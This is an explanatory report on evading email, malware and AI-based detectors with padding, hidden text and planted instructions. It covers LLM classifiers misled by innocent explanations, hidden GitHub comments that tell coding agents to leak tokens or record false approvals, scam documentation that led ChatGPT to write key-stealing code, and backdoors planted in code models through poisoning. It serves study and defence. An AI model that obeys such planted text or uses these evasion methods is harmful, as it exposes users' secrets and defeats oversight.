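Microsoft had a similar problem when it searched email for a set of invisible characters that attackers can use to pass hidden instructions to AI models. The first version of the search kept flagging harmless messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters (Microsoft, 2026). After excluding those emojis, Microsoft found a phishing campaign that had begun using the characters on 9 February 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent 2.37 million matching messages in a day, more than twice the minimum that Barracuda reported for a period of three and a half months.

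In the sample of these messages that Microsoft examined, the attackers had used single invisible characters to split words such as "funding". The sample contained no hidden instructions or borrowed text. Layers of Microsoft's defences that didn't depend on spotting the characters flagged more than 99 percent of the messages.

Sublime, Barracuda, Cisco and Microsoft all sell email security, so they benefit when customers believe that a threat is serious and that their product stops it. Each also has data only on the mail its own systems process. Their examples may still be accurate, but there is reason to be careful with words like "surge" and "widespread" when the companies give no totals.

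The most useful count for borrowed text comes from *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, a much smaller academic study. Researchers examined 386 phishing emails by hand and found substantial, meaningful hidden text in 59 of them, or about 15 percent. They describe this text as "often copied from legitimate sources" but don't say how often. Copying was therefore already familiar by June 2025, though 386 emails can't represent the billions that large companies process.

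### Whether the text really came from archives

The Adidas passage is almost certainly genuine. It advertises a members' sale from 3 to 10 April 2026 and double points on World Cup shirts from 10 to 27 April. A 4 April post on the bargain site Slickdeals, *adidas Ultrarun 5 Running Shoes* (niki4h, 2026), describes an Adidas offer for logged-in members that was running at the time. A staff discount notice from adidas (2024) has nearly the same legal wording and the same Portland address. A language model could write convincing small print but would be unlikely to get so many checkable details right by chance.

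The dates also limit where the attacker could have found the newsletter. It probably went out in early April, and Sublime described the phishing email on 5 May, so the copy was about a month old at most. That is too recent for an old web crawl or training dataset, but an archive that adds new mail every day would have contained it.

Bertiger and Wescott say the Adidas newsletter is in an email archive, and they name Milled and a similar site, Email Inspire, as examples. They don't identify a particular archived copy or explain how they know that the attacker used one. An archive is a reasonable guess because it is easy to search, but the text would look the same if the attacker had signed up for the newsletter.

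The origin of the story is much less certain. Bertiger and Wescott say it comes from a romance novel on GoodNovel, but they give no title, author or chapter. IT Brew reported that the attacker had hidden a whole novel, but the passage is shorter than a page and a half of a typical paperback. The passage also contains no romance. The characters talk about explaining a "resource" clearly to people who are seeing the information for the first time, and the passage ends with their goal of providing straightforward information. This scene would be strange in a romance novel, but it suits an email that pretends to explain health cover.

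This suggests that the attacker may have asked a language model for a calm, harmless story to go with the insurance lure. The passage closely resembles the conversations and project notes that Barracuda found in salted emails. Bertiger and Wescott say that the layout of both phishing emails has features typical of AI-generated messages, so the attacker was probably already using an AI tool.

All of this is inference, and finding the passage in a novel would overturn it. A web search for the characters' names and the story's wording found no match on GoodNovel or anywhere else. That counts only slightly against Bertiger and Wescott, because readers have to pay for some of GoodNovel's books and search engines may not have indexed those chapters. Both explanations could be true if someone used a language model to write a novel and posted it on GoodNovel.

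### What copied and generated text each offer an attacker

Copied text has probably passed other people's filters, and it may also have been in the training data of the filter it has to fool. Companies reuse their small print from one mailing to the next, so if that filter was trained on a lot of marketing email, parts of the Adidas passage may appear in its training data many times, always in legitimate messages. A model can imitate the style of a newsletter, but the attacker has less reason to think that a filter has accepted the model's exact sentences before.

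The details that make a copied passage convincing can also help a filter detect it. A filter that compares the text with the sender may flag an email about cloud storage that contains Adidas's name and address. Once defenders have identified a copied passage, they can also search for it in other emails, even if the sender's address and the visible lure have changed. A large archive makes it easy for an attacker to keep switching passages, but each new passage still has an original that defenders can find.

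Generated text avoids this problem because every email can have a different story, and Barracuda notes that AI produces such text quickly and at no cost. Varied filler defeats a search for repeated passages, but attackers still tend to reuse their lures, domains and ways of hiding text. Barracuda linked more than a million of these emails to one retail-themed operation, so its claim that the variation makes them "impossible to track" is an exaggeration. Microsoft traced most of the campaign it described to about 150 sender domains with similar finance-themed names.

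An attacker can also use a model to generate text that fits the lure, so that a filter is less likely to flag it as out of place. If that was the plan for the insurance email, it failed, because Sublime's agent still flagged the story as irrelevant. Generated text may also look machine-written, which a filter trained to detect such text could treat as a warning sign.

None of these companies has published a comparison of copied and generated text, so it isn't clear which works better. That probably depends on the filter. Copied text should do best against a filter that relies on resemblance to earlier legitimate mail, and generated text against one that checks for passages from earlier attacks. An attacker could also combine them by asking a model to reword a real newsletter while keeping most of its vocabulary.

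Some attackers use private correspondence instead. Scholten and Filar described a campaign in which the attacker pasted an unrelated customer-support conversation below the phishing lure, which they call a common way to make a message look like ordinary business email. A real support conversation probably looks more like a recipient's work email than a shoe advertisement does, but the attacker has to steal or find it first.

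## How well borrowed text works against current filters, and what stops it

Researchers need a controlled test to measure how often hidden text works, because they can't determine this from the phishing emails that security companies catch. In the test, they give a detector the same malicious messages with and without padding. The results depend on which parts of a message the detector reads and how it uses them to classify the message.

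### How padding affects three kinds of detector

Filters that count words are the easiest to evade, because harmless words offset suspicious ones. SpamBayes uses at most the 150 words with the most extreme scores, so a long legitimate passage can also displace the suspicious words from the calculation.

A fine-tuned neural classifier is a general language model, often BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT, that developers have trained further on labelled emails. It turns a message into a list of numbers that summarises the whole text, then converts this summary into a score. The model takes context into account, but a long stretch of ordinary business prose still changes the summary. These models usually process only about the first 500 word pieces of an email, so padding at the top can also push the lure past that limit.

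Some newer filters give the whole message source, including the formatting code, to a large language model and ask whether it is phishing. A capable model may notice that a passage doesn't belong, as Sublime Security's agent did with the story in the insurance email. But Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) explains that these models often can't tell which text is invisible to the recipient unless developers have trained or instructed them to ignore hidden content. A model that can't tell may treat a pasted newsletter as evidence of the email's purpose.

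### The PhishSigma++ experiment

*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared several detectors on 29,142 emails from public collections. Half were malicious, mostly phishing with some ordinary spam. Most of the legitimate half came from Enron, the failed energy company whose staff email became public. The researchers padded the malicious messages with text from legitimate emails and left the headers and links unchanged. At the highest setting, padding made up 80 percent of the body, four times the length of the original text.

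Their own detector, PhishSigma++, makes little use of the wording. It extracts 40 types of item from an email, such as the sender's domain, the reply address, link destinations, brand names and urgent phrases, and measures how closely items of different types match. In one example, an email claims to come from a company called HarborView, but the sender's domain has almost nothing in common with that name, so the pair scores about 0.05 out of 1. The comparisons produce 1,600 scores in total. An automated search selects the useful ones, and a simple classifier computes their weighted sum.

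The table gives each detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | No padding | 20% padding | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishSigma++ | 0.9675 | 0.9642 | 0.9642 | 0.9612 | 0.9579 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 0.9367 | 0.8472 | 0.7395 | 0.7345 | 0.7284 |
| BERT classifier | 0.8584 | 0.7930 | 0.7083 | 0.7003 | 0.6851 |
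| Naive Bayes filter | 0.8692 | 0.8366 | 0.7925 | 0.6914 | 0.4956 |
| SpamBayes | 0.9672 | 0.8080 | 0.3299 | 0.0633 | 0.0243 |

The legitimate emails didn't change, so false alarms should have stayed about the same. On that assumption, SpamBayes caught roughly two-thirds of the malicious emails at 20 percent padding and a fifth at 40 percent. At 80 percent it caught about 180 of 14,571.

A program that flagged every message in this collection would score 0.667, not far below DistilBERT's final score of 0.7284. DistilBERT went from catching about 94 percent of malicious emails to about 61 percent. Both BERT-type classifiers' scores had mostly fallen by the time padding reached 40 percent and changed little after that, possibly because text beyond their length limit has no effect.

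The comparison favoured PhishSigma++ in one respect, because Shang and colleagues retrained it on padded mail but used the two BERT-type classifiers as downloaded. Retraining can't explain the whole gap, though, because they also retrained the naive Bayes filter and it still fell to 0.4956.

That seems to conflict with Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining defeats good words. The results probably differ because Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer kept using the same list of words, which a filter can learn to associate with spam. Shang and colleagues used ordinary passages from legitimate emails, and a filter that learned to associate those words with spam would start blocking real mail. The passages probably came from the same collections as the legitimate test mail, so they resembled it more closely than an Adidas newsletter would.

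The attacker in this test did not adapt the padding to exploit a particular filter, so the results for the word-based detectors aren't a worst case. The attacker also did not try to change the items that PhishSigma++ compares. PhishSigma++ mostly ignores prose, so it should withstand added prose, and the experiment confirms that it does. Shang and colleagues leave other attacks for future work, including disguised links and the insertion of brand names into the sender's display name.

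Even without padding, PhishSigma++ wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the legitimate messages from one public collection, which would be far too many for a working mail system.

Evidence from real phishing is less dramatic. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* reports running its 386 emails through SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that relies largely on hand-written rules and gives higher scores to emails that look more like spam. Emails with meaningful hidden text didn't score significantly lower than the others. The best estimate was that they scored higher, but the margin of error was wide. The researchers tested only one filter and couldn't compare each email with an unpadded version, so the results don't rule out an effect.

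### When random padding fails and chosen words work

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, September 2026) seems at first to contradict the PhishSigma++ results. It presents a detector built to protect AI email assistants from hidden instructions. The detector gives a weight to each word and short phrase, and also checks whether an email asks the assistant to do something its user didn't request.

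Padding attacks with random legitimate emails did not reduce the share that the detector caught. Padding them with the emails that the detector scored as least risky had only a modest effect. The researchers then looked up the words with the most negative weights, which were ordinary ones such as "please", and repeated them until the padding was as long as the attack. The detector then missed more attacks, but the researchers don't report how many.

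In both studies, padding works only if it contains words that lower the detector's score. A phishing filter learns to separate malicious from legitimate mail, so almost any passage from a legitimate email will contain such words. The harmless examples that Hashmi and colleagues used to train their detector included many texts that merely resembled attacks and few everyday emails. Ordinary email vocabulary therefore probably did little to raise or lower the detector's score, and a random passage was unlikely to contain enough words that lowered it.

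An attacker who knows a filter's weights can choose words that help a message get through, rather than guessing. Outsiders rarely know the weights, but Lowd and Meek showed that they can still find such words by sending test messages and seeing which ones pass.

More complex models have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes adding chosen "magic words" or sentences to spam and testing fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, an early language model. Under some conditions the models flagged no spam. The results varied greatly with where the text was added, and sentences worked slightly better than separate words.

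### What happens with large language models

Cisco Talos showed that hidden text can change how a language model interprets an email. Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full source of a phishing email disguised as an Outlook password notice and asked about the email's intent. Its answer was "neutral", but changed to "positive" after Talos added a little hidden text. In a second example, the answer changed from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting".

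This example involves one email and one small model, so it can't establish a success rate. A security product might use the model's answers as clues, alongside its checks on the sender and links, but the answers were not verdicts on whether the email was phishing.

Researchers have tested stronger models, but with added claims and instructions rather than borrowed text. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested 189 phishing emails with six kinds of inserted message, all telling the model that the email was safe. GPT-4o misclassified 1.1 percent of the resulting 1,134 emails, Grok-3 misclassified 1.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 misclassified 2.9 percent.

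The researchers had first used GPT-4o to rewrite the 189 emails in polished business language. When the rewritten emails contained no inserted message, GPT-4o missed 4.2 percent of them and Claude missed 12.7 percent, while Grok caught them all. The inserted messages seem to have made the emails easier for GPT-4o and Claude to catch. A blunt order to call an email safe may itself be a warning sign, which would give attackers a reason to prefer newsletter copy that contains no orders.

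Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) report much higher failure rates for phishing websites in *Clouding the Mirror*. They made 2,000 fake login pages containing messages for an AI detector, and most of the messages were hidden or hard for a visitor to notice. They gave each model the page's code, a screenshot and the web address. Without the messages, every model recognised the pages as phishing. With the messages and a simple prompt, the attack succeeded 39.9 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 84.7 percent against Llama 4 Maverick, with Grok 4 Fast and Gemma 3 in between.

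The two studies' results differ partly because they counted answers differently. Koide and colleagues treated a refusal or a garbled answer as a success for the attacker, since either could break an automated system. Hasan and colleagues left out answers they couldn't interpret.

The most successful messages in the website test gave the page an innocent explanation, such as a university's security training. They worked 58.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3 percent against Grok. These messages are the closest either study came to borrowed text, because they can mislead without giving an order. Neither study measured the success rate of borrowed text against strong models. It could be much lower, because an advertisement for running shoes doesn't explain why a fake login page exists, as a training notice does.

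Koide and colleagues also tested a defence that told the model to treat everything on the page as untrusted evidence, gave it a list of the brand's real domains, and checked that its answer had the right format. The attack's success rate fell to 0.3 percent for GPT-5 but only to 61.7 percent for Llama 4. On copies of 25 real phishing pages with added messages, the defence reduced the rate for GPT-5 from 52 percent with the simple prompt to 8.9 percent. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose much of this protection even if it kept the same defence.

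### Judging only what the recipient sees

The most direct defence against hidden padding is to remove it before the detector reads the message. Software can do this by deleting any text that the formatting code hides. It can also display the email as a mail program would, take a screenshot and read the text from that.

The first method is practical on a large scale. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it on 2.9 million phishing emails in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. They deleted text that the code marked as hidden or told the mail program not to display, then had GPT-5.1 sort the emails by subject and tactic. These two rules wouldn't remove text in a tiny font or in the background colour, and the attackers that Barracuda described combined several methods in one email.

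Reading the text from a picture of the email deals with more of these tricks, because it no longer matters how the text was hidden. It also captures words placed inside images, which *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* found in 47 percent of its sample. However, this takes much more computing power, and distorted letters or busy backgrounds cause errors.

Any rule for ignoring hidden text also gives attackers something new to exploit. In March 2004, after SpamAssassin's developers had changed how the filter handled invisible text, a user pointed out the problem in SpamAssassin's *Bayes can be circumvented by faking invisible or near-invisible text* (2004). A spammer could choose colours or code that made the filter treat the advertisement itself as invisible and skip it, although people could still read it.

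Attackers can also leave padding visible, in small, pale print far below the lure, where few people will look. Software that reads the whole displayed email will still pick it up. Koide and colleagues found that models with better vision were more likely to read faint text on a web page, and so were more exposed to messages placed there.

### Comparing hidden text with visible text

Deleting hidden text also destroys evidence. In a 2005 discussion on the SpamAssassin site, a user proposed giving the word-counting part of the filter only the visible text. Loren Wilton replied that this kind of padding had proved a very good sign of spam.

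A filter can instead examine an email both with and without its hidden text. SpamAssassin's *RFE*, a feature request from the same period, describes a spam full of innocent words in white type. A rule detected the invisible text, but the filter counted the words anyway and let the message through. The user who filed the request suggested processing the visible text separately. A modern filter could classify both versions and treat the email as suspicious if the hidden text is what makes it look safe. It could also check whether the hidden and visible text are about the same topic.

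Blocking every email with hidden text would be simpler, but Google's *Email sender guidelines* may not support doing so. They tell senders not to use formatting code to hide content, and warn that Gmail might mark such messages as spam. But Word to the Wise's *No, Google doesn’t hate responsive design* (2024) argues that the rule is aimed at deception and that ordinary marketers needn't worry.

Marketers have good reasons to hide parts of an email. They do it to switch between phone and computer layouts and, as Litmus' *Gmail Now Supports display* explains, to set the inbox preview line without repeating it in the body. Gmail has supported the code for this since 2016.

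A ban on hidden text could block far more legitimate emails than phishing emails. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 are phishing. If 15 percent of the phishing emails contain meaningful hidden text, as in the sample of 386, the ban catches 150 of them. If 20 percent of the legitimate emails also contain hidden text (an invented figure), the ban blocks 19,800 legitimate emails, or 132 for every phishing email it catches.

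Comparing subject matter should avoid most of these mistakes, because a second layout repeats the visible message and a preview line usually introduces it. The comparison works less well against generated text that matches the lure's subject.

### Relying on links and sender identity

Padding an email leaves its links and sender details unchanged, so PhishSigma++ held up well. Most security companies combine several kinds of evidence. Links are especially useful because 73 percent of the phishing emails that Park and colleagues studied asked the recipient to visit a web address.

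The other emails give filters less to check. The share of invoice scams that ask people to phone a number or make contact in some other way outside email rose from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025. Many also put the fake invoice in a PDF, so a filter that reads only the body of the email finds little.

Attackers get past sender checks in a different way. Mail systems use standards called SPF, DKIM and DMARC to confirm that an email came from the domain it names. Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These standards prevent a stranger from sending mail as adidas.com, but a criminal can register a new domain and set them up correctly. The attackers in the campaign Barracuda described did this with DKIM.

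A filter therefore also needs to know which domains belong to which brand. In the HarborView example, the sender's address and the link's real destination share a domain, so comparing them doesn't expose the fraud. The filter can catch the email by checking whether that domain belongs to HarborView, the claimed sender. A list of genuine domains makes this check more reliable, but someone has to keep it up to date, and it will never include every small business.

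Stricter checking can also block legitimate organisations that few people have heard of. Koide and colleagues tested their defence on 250 ordinary, little-visited websites. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of them with the defence, about the same as without it. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 25.2 percent with the defence, up from 6.5 percent with the simple prompt.

### Matching hidden text against known newsletters

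Defenders can search the same archives as attackers. A security company could collect newsletters, divide them into short overlapping runs of words and store a digital fingerprint of each run. When an email arrived with hidden text, a filter would check that text for matching fingerprints. If the text matched an Adidas newsletter but neither Adidas nor its mailing company had sent the email, the filter would treat the email as suspicious. Checking only hidden text would avoid flagging newsletters that people forward to friends.

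None of the studies above tested this defence, but it would probably have caught the Adidas email if the collection was up to date. A collection refreshed only once a year would have missed such a recent newsletter.

Borrowed text also comes from sources other than newsletters. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* describes hidden passages that included news articles, Wikipedia entries and automated messages such as order confirmations. A company could add public sources like these to its collection, but it couldn't collect private correspondence in the same way. The search also wouldn't find text that an AI model had written or thoroughly reworded, so matching is unlikely to work as the main defence.

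## Code hosts as a source and a carrier of attack text

Attackers can pad malicious programs with harmless text, as they do with phishing emails, and can take that text from legitimate software on a code host such as GitHub. But people and machines use a code host's contents in more ways than they use old newsletters. Developers install software from code hosts, so a malicious program that gets past a scanner may run on their computers. AI companies train models on the code, and many projects use AI agents (language models that can run commands and change files) to sort bug reports and review proposed changes.

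These agents often have access to secrets, such as a token that lets them change the project. They also read text from strangers. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), and an agent may read it as soon as it appears.

### How text from a game fooled an antivirus program

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security firm, got known malware past Cylance, an antivirus product based on a neural network, by adding text from the video game Rocket League. Cylance measured 7,000 features of a file and combined them into a score, from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. Many of the features depended on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program, such as menu labels and error messages.

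Cylance also kept a short list of exceptions that could override the score, including one for the game. The researchers guessed that the company had later retrained its model to recognise the game, and that the game's strings would therefore raise a file's score. They bought the game, extracted its strings and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The tool still worked, but its score rose from −852 to 999.

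This was a good word attack applied to a program instead of an email. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the project took about a week. Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90 percent of a sample of 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives the second figure as over 83 percent.

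The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed the problem but disputed its severity, saying it was "not a universal bypass" because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the bypass succeeded in 50 percent of the company's internal tests. The center noted that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

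Cylance responded by adding checks for tampering, training the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the known strings but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. Cylance told the center that it had fully fixed the flaw. But in September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and said it had been unable to check the business edition.

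### Newer evidence of reputable software as cover

The Cylance case shows that text from reputable software can disguise malware, but the researchers took that text from a game they had bought. An attacker could get similar material from a code host for free. There is little evidence of how often attackers do this, and the best recent measurements come from laboratories.

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) disguised malware by changing its list of imports, the Windows functions that a program declares it may use. A text editor and a program that encrypts files need different functions, so many detectors treat this list as evidence of what a program does. The researchers collected 3,121 files from ordinary software, such as office programs and video players, and trained a model to choose imports typical of one category of this software. They only added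 imports, because removing any could have broken the malware.

The researchers' own detector caught 87.5 percent of malware before the change and 30 percent after they added 20 imports. They also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products, and the number of products that flagged a file fell by an average of 54.5 percent. The weakness therefore extends beyond their own detector. However, the attacker in this test knew which features the detector used and had suitable training data, which is more than many real attackers have.

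Some security teams now have a language model read the evidence from a suspicious file, so an attacker can supply an explanation as well as familiar features. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) added a false story to malware, claiming that the program was part of a real security product and that its suspicious behaviour was normal for such a product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recognised 35 of 50 samples as malicious, and the story changed its verdict to harmless on 30 of them. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but they also rated some files as less serious or gave less confident verdicts.

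A version that gave the model direct orders changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts. This is consistent with Koide and colleagues' finding that innocent explanations worked best on fake login pages. Adding a defensive instruction to verify the file's claims roughly halved the number of samples Gemini judged harmless, but 42.9 percent of the malicious samples still passed.

The researchers wrote the story themselves, borrowing a product's identity but not its documentation. The one real attack they mention was less subtle. In 2025, the security company Check Point found malware containing instructions to AI analysers, and the model it was tested on detected the instructions and did not follow them.

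Software packages, the ready-made components that developers install, are another likely place to find borrowed code. An attacker who copies a real package and adds a few malicious lines can hide them among a lot of harmless code. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) warns that JavaScript packages contain many files that can hide malicious code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which describes a scanner for Python packages, warns that attackers "might try inserting benign sequences". Both warnings are plausible, but neither paper counts the attackers who have done this.

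Scanners can reduce the effect of such padding by extracting only the code relevant to a suspicious action. This is similar to removing hidden text from an email before classifying it, except that the scanner has to work out which code is relevant.

### How researchers searched GitHub for hidden text

The evidence about planted text is much better. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. About two-thirds of the material came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests created by people and programs from June to September 2026. The rest came from an archive that goes back to August 2025 and covers only part of GitHub's activity.

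Text is easy to hide on GitHub because the site displays a formatted version of what a user writes. Its formatting language allows HTML comments, which stay in the source text but don't appear on the page. A maintainer looking at an issue sees an ordinary bug report, while an agent that receives the source text also gets the comment.

The researchers first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed some obvious sources of false alarms, 123 results remained, and only seven were what they were looking for. Of the 116 false alarms, the largest group, 53, was ordinary English that happened to match a phrase. Another 29 were security discussions or reports that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of detection software. This breakdown only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that keyword searches on GitHub mostly find people talking about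 prompt injection.

They therefore searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. After a filter removed routine notes left by software tools, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. One language model picked out 34,448 that might be addressed to AI, and a stronger model kept 13,141.

Most of the hidden text came from templates, the forms a project gives contributors to fill in. GitHub copies a template's hidden notes into every new issue or pull request, so each contributor seems to have written them. The researchers compared the hidden text with each project's current and past templates and removed 7,890 items that had no other hidden text. They checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and accepted 2,281. That is about 16 per million items searched, close to the rate another study found on the open web.

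Automated labelling marked 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of those labels were correct. The reviewers found another 11 attacks under a different label, for a total of 43. The automated count was therefore more than 20 times too high.

### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

The same sentence can be a setting or an attack, depending on who wrote it and whose agent reads it. A project may tell its own agent to skip an issue as part of managing its work, but an outsider's instruction to that agent to skip a security check is an attack. Nakibly and Babo therefore counted text as an attack when it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, regardless of who wrote it.

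Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the agent that reads it usually belongs to the project's maintainers. Maintainers write the README, a project's introductory page, and visitors' agents read it. An attack in a README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, so it should be rarer. The researchers checked the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's version of likes, and found two attacks in four READMEs, because each attack also appeared in a renamed copy of the project. In one, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a cryptocurrency token.

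The table shows the 2,281 findings in issues, pull requests and comments.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping outside agents | 345 | A request to leave one section for a human |
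| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An order to reveal an access token |

In two-thirds of the findings, projects were steering their own agents. Hidden comments suit this purpose because agents already read the discussion and people don't have to see the clutter. In one system, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the task goes to the earliest claim. Such steering grew from 1.9 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

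The top five projects account for 56 percent of this category. The true total is probably much higher than 1,519, because almost half of these messages were in comments, which the complete collection left out.

These messages could also help attackers. The researchers found 47, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could copy the format from a public thread and post a false approval, which would combine borrowing with planting. The researchers saw no such attack, and they didn't check whether the programs that read these messages verify who posted them.

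### What the attacks tried to do

The 43 attacks amount to about one in every 3.3 million items, but many of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were on projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine mentioned the tools or output fields of the agent they targeted, so the attacker must have read the project's public configuration files.

Nineteen of the attacks were attempts to steal secrets. In one, a bug report for Google's Gemini command-line program contained a hidden note disguised as a maintenance procedure. The note instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy its access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

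Another 16 tried to get an agent to do the attacker a favour. One account posted eleven of these as nearly identical issues in its own projects, asking any agent that worked on them to follow the account and star its projects. A final eight tried to change an agent's verdict, for example by claiming that someone had already approved an issue.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still counted these attacks, because such a service can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher's test from a malicious attack.

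Few projects removed the attacks. When the researchers checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. Seven of the eight deleted items were the requests for stars, which disappeared along with the projects containing them. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent can still read it months later.

The total of 43 is a minimum. The search didn't cover visible instructions, program code or the configuration files that agents read, and the language models that screened the hidden text may have missed some attacks. Still, the collection was large enough that this kind of hidden attack probably wasn't common on GitHub in mid-2026.

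### Whether the attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. They recorded the commands each model requested but ran none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed all or part of the instructions in eight cases, or 19 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models never did. When the researchers removed the hidden comments and repeated the test, no attack worked on any model.

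Luna was most vulnerable to attacks meant to produce a false verdict. It followed four of those eight attacks, and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model like Luna.

The stronger models sometimes resisted the attack by giving no answer at all. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of the 43 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. A refusal blocks the attack but also leaves the bug report unsorted, so an attacker could use hidden text just to stop an agent from working.

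The experiment doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. Each model gave only one response per case, while a real agent may take many steps, and real projects use different prompts and safeguards.

Removing hidden comments is an effective defence against these attacks, and GitHub already does it for its Copilot cloud agent. But it would also remove the hidden messages that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when it comes from outsiders. They also advise projects to keep secrets away from any agent that reads outsiders' issues, which limits the damage if the filter misses an attack.

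Code can also carry an attack. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious code hidden in copies of real projects in a laboratory. After the researchers' software had repeatedly adjusted the disguise to get past the agent, the code took effect during ordinary tasks in more than 60 percent of cases on average. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), also a laboratory study, found that models asked to download recently popular projects by name guessed the wrong owner 92 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore register the wrong address in advance and plant instructions there.

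### Fake documentation that reached a model's answers

An attacker can also plant text for a model to learn from, and at least one person seems to have lost money as a result. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a trading site that had no official service for such programs. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam address. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

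*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. This would have helped the scam reach people directly, so the scammers may not have had AI models in mind. No one outside OpenAI can tell which pages the model learned the address from.

The researchers then looked for similar cases. They started with known scam sites, had language models write ordinary programming requests related to each site's content, and gave these requests to four models released in 2024. On average, 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, since every request in the test was based on a scam site.

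Chen and colleagues also tested seven models from 2025 on 1,377 requests that had produced malicious addresses from all four of the earlier models. The newer models produced malicious addresses in 12.9 to 47.3 percent of cases. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the requests were chosen for having caused trouble before, but the problem did carry over from one generation of models to the next. Taking down a scam page doesn't remove its address from a model that has already learned it, so they recommend checking every address in generated code against lists of known scams.

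### Poisoned training code

A 2021 study by Schuster and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison a code-completion model with a handful of crafted files in its training data, making it suggest insecure code, and could aim the effect at a particular project, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes one result in which poisoned models recommended a weak form of encryption whenever a program used encryption, which made the attack easier to notice.

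Later attacks were harder to detect. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues hid the insecure code in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program, and Yan and colleagues used language models to write insecure code that security scanners missed. Tran and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when its input had a particular formatting style, and it did so in up to 95 percent of cases. But this attack relies on people downloading a model the attacker has trained, so the result doesn't show that planting files on a code host would have the same effect.

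Planted code must survive the checks developers apply to training data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) lists three conditions. The code must still compile, or software will reject it. It must behave like the original program, or tests and reviewers may catch it. Its trigger must be rare in normal code, so the backdoor doesn't appear at the wrong time.

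The latest experiment suggests that ordinary prose, which doesn't have to compile or pass any tests, can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. Some of the poisoned documents looked like change notes, forum answers or technical manuals. They stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command that would download and run a program from the attacker. The researchers then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands.

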